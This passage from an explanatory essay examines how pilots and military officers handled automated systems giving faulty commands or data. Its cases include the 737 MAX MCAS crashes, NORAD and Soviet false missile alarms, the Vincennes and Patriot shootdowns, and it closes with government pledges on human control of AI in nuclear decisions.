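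|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 seconds | MCAS trims nose-down | From 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 12 seconds | A pilot trims nose-up briefly | 2.4 |
| 20 seconds | MCAS activates again | 0.4 |
| 28 seconds | The pilots trim nose-up | 2.3 |
| 35 seconds | The first officer calls for the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes 11 seconds | A pilot makes two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes 20 seconds | MCAS trims nose-down for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |

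With the electric trim off, the pilots had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser. The engines were still near take-off power, and at the aircraft's high speed the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The electric trim must have been on again later, since it responded to the pilots' brief inputs, and this also allowed MCAS to act one last time.

The design depended on pilots reacting quickly. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of a US House committee, federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

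On flight 302, a pilot first corrected the trim after 12 seconds. By then MCAS had moved it the full 2.5 units. At the recorded rate, it would have moved about 1.1 units in the four seconds assumed for a pilot's response. The pilot restored only 0.3 of a unit, so the second activation started from an already dangerous position. The assumption was therefore wrong about the size of the correction as well as the reaction time. A prompt response would have helped much less if the pilot had still restored only a small part of the movement.

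Boeing had tested how pilots responded to an unwanted stabiliser movement by simulating only that movement. The NTSB pointed out in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) that on both accident flights the false angle-of-attack reading also made the airspeed and altitude on the two pilots' displays disagree and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. The crews were already working on these problems when the nose began to drop. A test with only one symptom shows the pilot where to look, much as the alerts did in the drone experiment at Duke University.

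The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The software now compares the readings from the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS activates only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and it can no longer move the stabiliser too far for the pilot to control the nose with the column. Pilots also receive a message when the sensors disagree, and they practise MCAS failures in a simulator.

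The new MCAS compares only two sensors, so when they disagree it cannot identify the faulty one and shuts off, leaving the pilot to fly. That is acceptable because a pilot can fly the aircraft without it. The comparison would not detect two sensors stuck at similar angles, as on Lufthansa 1829, but the limits on movement would still reduce the harm. The false stall warning can continue even when MCAS is off. EASA, which cleared the aircraft in January 2021, allowed crews to stop the control column shaking by pulling a circuit breaker. In December 2022, the US Congress required Boeing to add a third angle-of-attack value, obtained by calculation, and a way to silence the warning, with a deadline tied to the approval of the larger MAX 10.

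### The error each arrangement risks

| Arrangement | Error it prevents | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot must obey | A pilot rejects a true command | A pilot obeys a false command |
| The machine hands back | The machine acts on corrupted data | An unprepared pilot loses control, or a true warning disappears with the rejected data |
| The machine keeps acting | A pilot responds too late to a real danger | The machine acts on corrupted data faster than the pilot can diagnose the fault |

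Requiring the pilot to obey the machine is most useful when the machine has better information, as TCAS had on a dark night with two aircraft closing at 700 knots. It is least useful when the pilot has conclusive evidence, as in the case covered by the clear-daylight exception for terrain warnings. It also works better when a false command does little harm. A TCAS command usually moves an aircraft a few hundred feet and ends within a minute, but the original MCAS could repeat a false command without limit, so a single bad sensor was enough to take away all the pilot's control over the aircraft's pitch.

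Handing control back works only if the pilot has a procedure that doesn't need the missing data. After an airspeed failure in cruise, that procedure is to hold pitch and engine power steady. A designer who relies on it must make sure that pilots have practised it at high altitude and that the remaining warnings keep their usual meaning. Otherwise, correctly rejecting bad data can start an accident, as it did on flight 447.

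A pilot's right to overrule the automation also does little good if the pilot cannot use it in time. On Lufthansa 1829 and Qantas 72, the crews had trouble working out what to switch off. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches within 35 seconds, but by then they could no longer turn the wheel meant to replace the electric trim.

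## Decisions within minutes in missile warning and air defence

The people who watch for missile and air attacks have only minutes, and sometimes seconds, to decide whether the data on their screens is correct, even though nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A pilot who obeys a false collision warning, by contrast, can return to the old altitude a minute later.

| Case | The machine's output | The people's judgement | Time |
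|---|---|---|---|
| US missile warning, 1979 and 1980 | False attack | Right: they asked other sensors | Judged false within minutes |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | False attack | Right, but without proof | About 15 minutes until radar could confirm |
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Sound data on an airliner | Wrong: they misread the data | Under 4 minutes |
| Patriot battery, 2003 | Aircraft classed as a missile | Wrong: they followed the machine | About 1 minute |

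### False attacks on American screens

In 1979 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected missile warnings in a bunker in Colorado and passed them to three other command posts. One was in the Pentagon, and another belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains that satellites detected the heat of rocket motors and ground radars tracked the missiles themselves. The satellites and the newest coastal radar also reported submarine-launched missiles directly to all four posts, so officers could compare those reports with NORAD's processed version.

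On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, but within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. The defense secretary, Harold Brown, explained the alarm in a memo to President Carter, which Odom forwarded to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski (Odom, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979).

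Brown wrote that a conference of senior officers took less than six minutes to rule out an attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to give its own assessment. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off in response to the alarm, but the president was not aboard.

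According to the records, a simulated attack used for testing software somehow reached the live display, though newspapers blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

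The next serious alarm, which had a different cause, came at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, when SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. SAC telephoned NORAD, which saw none. Bomber crews started their engines anyway. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screen showed different numbers. At one point, according to a declassified account held by the National Security Archive, it showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

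Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers rejected the data within minutes: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different information. A faulty 46-cent chip probably caused the false data. NORAD continually tested its lines with filler messages that had the same format as real warnings but zeros for the missile counts. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. The sensors and NORAD's analysis were sound, and the corruption arose afterwards, in messages that NORAD's staff could not see.

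Three days later, engineers ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then added error checks, a display of outgoing messages and a different format for the filler. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. About four years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* summarised testimony that false events were still occurring.

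Starting the engines was a deliberate precaution. SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so the ones on the ground had to be ready to leave on any warning, however doubtful. Crews could shut the engines down in minutes, but another country might notice the alert and react. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers could see an American alert and begin their own, a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

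### Waiting for a second kind of sensor

Satellites and radars rarely make the same mistake, because they detect different things. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported echoes from the moon as missiles, but an infrared satellite would not register the moon as a burning rocket motor. Sunlight on a cloud can set off a false alarm from the satellite without producing a radar echo.

Suppose each kind of sensor falsely reports an attack once a year, for ten minutes. If the errors are independent, the rate at which they overlap is

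λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the yearly rates and τ₁ and τ₂ are the durations in years. Here the two durations add up to 20 minutes, or 20/525,600 of a year, so both kinds would report an attack together only once in about 26,000 years. A fault in a shared computer can remove most of this protection, just as ice can when it freezes several aircraft sensors together. The test data of 1979 made NORAD's display show an attack that neither kind of sensor had detected. The officers were able to reject it because they could also see what the sensors themselves were reporting.

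This protection takes time. A land-based missile arrives in about 30 minutes. Satellites can give 25 to 30 minutes of warning, but the northern radars gave only about 15, so waiting for them used up roughly half of the available time. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast leaves much less time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes how William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, heard that a radar had detected such a missile off Oregon and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". This seems to have been the alarm of 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon registered a falling piece of an old rocket as a missile.

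A defender who waits can also lose evidence. Hart and Goldwater point out that missiles from submarines could destroy many sensors and command posts before the land-based missiles arrived. An attacker who knows that the defender requires two kinds of confirmation has a reason to disable the source of one of them first.

Sometimes a few more minutes of data from the same sensors are enough to resolve an ambiguous warning. In March 1980, US sensors correctly detected missiles that a Soviet submarine crew had launched in training. One missile's early track was consistent with a target in Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon, so senior officers held a conference. According to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive, they ended it five minutes later, when they knew that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

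Robert Gates, a former CIA director, describes in his memoirs a false alarm in which the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. William Odom, a military assistant, woke national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom told him that other warning systems showed no missiles. Gates attributes the alarm to the test data of 1979, but the hour and the figure of 2,200 fit the alarm caused by a faulty chip in June 1980 at least as well.

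### Stanislav Petrov's judgement

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, setting off an alarm in a bunker south of Moscow. The number of reported launches soon rose to five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was valid, and he reported it as false.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) gives Petrov's reasons. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) reprints what he later told a reporter: "I had a funny feeling in my gut".

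The small number of missiles was good evidence of a false alarm. Suppose one real attack in 100 would begin with so few launches, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing only five missiles then divides the odds of a real attack by 50. The lack of radar detections was much weaker evidence at first. The radars could detect a missile only in about the last 15 minutes of its flight, so they would have shown nothing for the first half of the flight whether or not the attack was real.

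Petrov's reasoning would not have exposed every false alarm. Wright (2015) emphasises in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the 1979 test data simulated a full-scale attack. An officer who asked only whether the attack was large enough to be plausible would have accepted it as real.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that the satellite detected sunlight reflected from high clouds over a missile base in Montana. The sun, the base and the satellite were almost exactly in line that night. They call this a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union did next. The following year it apparently began using another satellite to watch the same bases from a different angle. Both satellites detected infrared light, but a reflection bright enough to cause a false alarm in one would not reach the other. A second sensor of the same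 kind can therefore be enough to reveal an error that depends on the sensor's position.

Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war on his own. At least three levels of command stood between him and a decision to launch, and the computers may already have sent the alarm to the General Staff. As far as outsiders can reconstruct Soviet plans, a satellite warning could at most have led to a preliminary order preparing the forces to retaliate, and they would have launched missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Forden and colleagues are less certain about who could have ordered a launch at the time. Petrov did not know what his superiors would do if he confirmed the warning, but reporting it as false made a dangerous response less likely at every later step.

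### The airliner and the USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran's air force used the same airfield. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. Seven minutes after it took off, they fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

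The ship's Aegis air-defence system had recorded the flight correctly. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the recording with what the crew remembered seeing and hearing shortly before the launch.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,000 feet | About 7,800 feet |
| Vertical movement | Climbing | Descending |
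| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification signal | Civilian | Military, as from an F-14 |

The false identification probably began with a reply from another aircraft. An operator had pointed the ship's identification equipment at the airfield and may have left it aimed there while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground could then have answered, and the operator would have attributed its reply to the airliner.

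Fogarty found no fault in the system that could explain the altitude reports. He concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. After one crew member announced an F-14, others seem to have interpreted the numbers to fit an attack. The display also made the mistake easier, because the large screen in front of the captain did not show altitude and operators had to compare successive figures on a small readout to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

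According to the review by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. In that time he was also directing the fight with the gunboats. One officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the warning. The ship sent most of its radio warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, so the airliner's failure to answer was weak evidence of who was flying it.

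The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, watched the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat. This suggests that the evidence was clear enough to reach the right answer in the time available, although the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats.

The crew's sensor measured the altitude correctly, so another sensor would have done little to prevent the error. As with the faulty chip at NORAD, the data went wrong between the sensor and the person deciding. On the *Vincennes*, the crew misreported the altitude to the captain, who could have checked the readout himself. Crowe recommended better displays of altitude. Nobody can know whether a correct report would have changed the captain's decision, since he also believed that the aircraft had identified itself as a fighter and had ignored his warnings.

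### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification query, got no reply, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

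The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry, whose findings Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It had also focused on general threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

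The classification rule was too broad, because its designers had based it on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a descending aircraft could meet its criteria. The lack of a reply seemed to confirm the computer's classification, but investigators thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was also working on its own because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture that might have shown a friendly aircraft returning.

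The crew therefore had little evidence that the machine was wrong, and it would be unfair to explain their decision by automation bias alone. Waiting was the most useful way to get better evidence, but it looked extremely dangerous because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed them before they were sure.

The base rate was another reason for doubt, though the crew could not easily use it. According to a 2005 report by the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With 60 batteries operating, there could have been millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even an error rate of one in a million could have caused several false alarms. In early April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

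### How long to wait before retaliating

The time available to check a nuclear warning depends partly on policy. A state can plan to launch its missiles before the attacking ones arrive, or to absorb the attack and retaliate with what survives.

The argument for a quick launch is that missiles in fixed silos are easy targets. An attacker has less to gain from striking silos it expects to be empty when its warheads arrive. Keeping the option open may also deter an attacker who is unsure whether the defender would use it. A defender that waits could also lose its command posts, and with them the ability to order any retaliation.

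Odom argued against the option in 1979, after it had entered the US war plan. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that US land-based missiles were under attack. He added that too little thought had gone into the targets, because American missiles launched this way would hit "empty Soviet silos".

Wright also objects that missiles on submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate later. This argument is strong for a state whose submarines are hard to find and can still receive orders afterwards, but weaker for one that has few submarines at sea or fears losing contact with them. A state that can retaliate later loses much less by treating a true warning as false for half an hour, so it can demand far stronger evidence before launching.

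A longer delay can bring other risks. The Soviet Union planned to retaliate after an attack, but feared that a first strike would kill its leaders. In the 1980s it developed Perimeter, a partly automated system for that case. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. This reduced the pressure to act on an early warning, but left the final decision to those few officers, who depended on automated evidence.

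Some critics would take land-based missiles off high alert, so that nobody could launch them within minutes on a false warning. Opponents reply that a government might put the missiles back on alert in a crisis, and its adversary could mistake this for preparation to attack.

### Why these cases do not give a rate

Officers rejected the false attack warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983, but this does not show that people usually correct machines. Those warnings became famous because they were frightening, and the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases became famous because people died. A crew that holds its fire after a wrong classification may leave no public record.

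Even the less famous alarms are hard to count, because NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers before June 1980. Its spokesmen could only estimate two or three a year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that test data twice entered the US warning system as real on 5 and 6 March 1980. In one case an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors at once, but they knew that tests were under way, which made these cases easier than the alarm of November 1979.

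Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. They held four higher-level conferences to assess a threat and never needed the final kind, which would have included the president. Some of the detections came from real launches, so not all 147 conferences tested whether people accept a false attack. Even if all had been independent tests of this, a record without a mistake would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 2%.

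We also cannot tell from the record how often people would reject a true warning, because no attack came, and an officer who called every alarm false without looking at the screen would have been right every time.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, points out that officers could have been much readier to believe a false alarm if it had come during a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. They would have had some reason to believe it, because a crisis makes an attack more likely even before any alarm, but a crisis also increases the harm a mistake would do.

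### What governments have said about AI

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

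In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It called for human control and oversight of such systems. The United States and Russia were among the states that voted against it.

These commitments deal mainly with who makes the decision, and none of them bans AI from the systems that detect and classify an attack. The Patriot crew also had the final decision, but a computer had made the classification and they had a minute to question it. The American wording goes further than most because it covers actions that inform the president's decision. It does not specify how much of the original sensor data a person must see, or how long they must have to examine it.
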